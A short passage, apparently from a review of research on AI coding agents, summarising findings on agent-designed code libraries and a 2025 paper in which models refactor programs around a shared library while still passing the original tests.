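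The agents that used the libraries often rewrote functions that the libraries already contained. According to Orlanski, they wrote extra code mainly because the agent-written libraries were rigid or hard to use, not because anything was missing. Results improved when the designers received more specific guidance and had other agents try out the library. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025) also combines free design with a check. Models reorganise existing programs around a shared library and may define any functions they like, but the programs must still pass their original tests.
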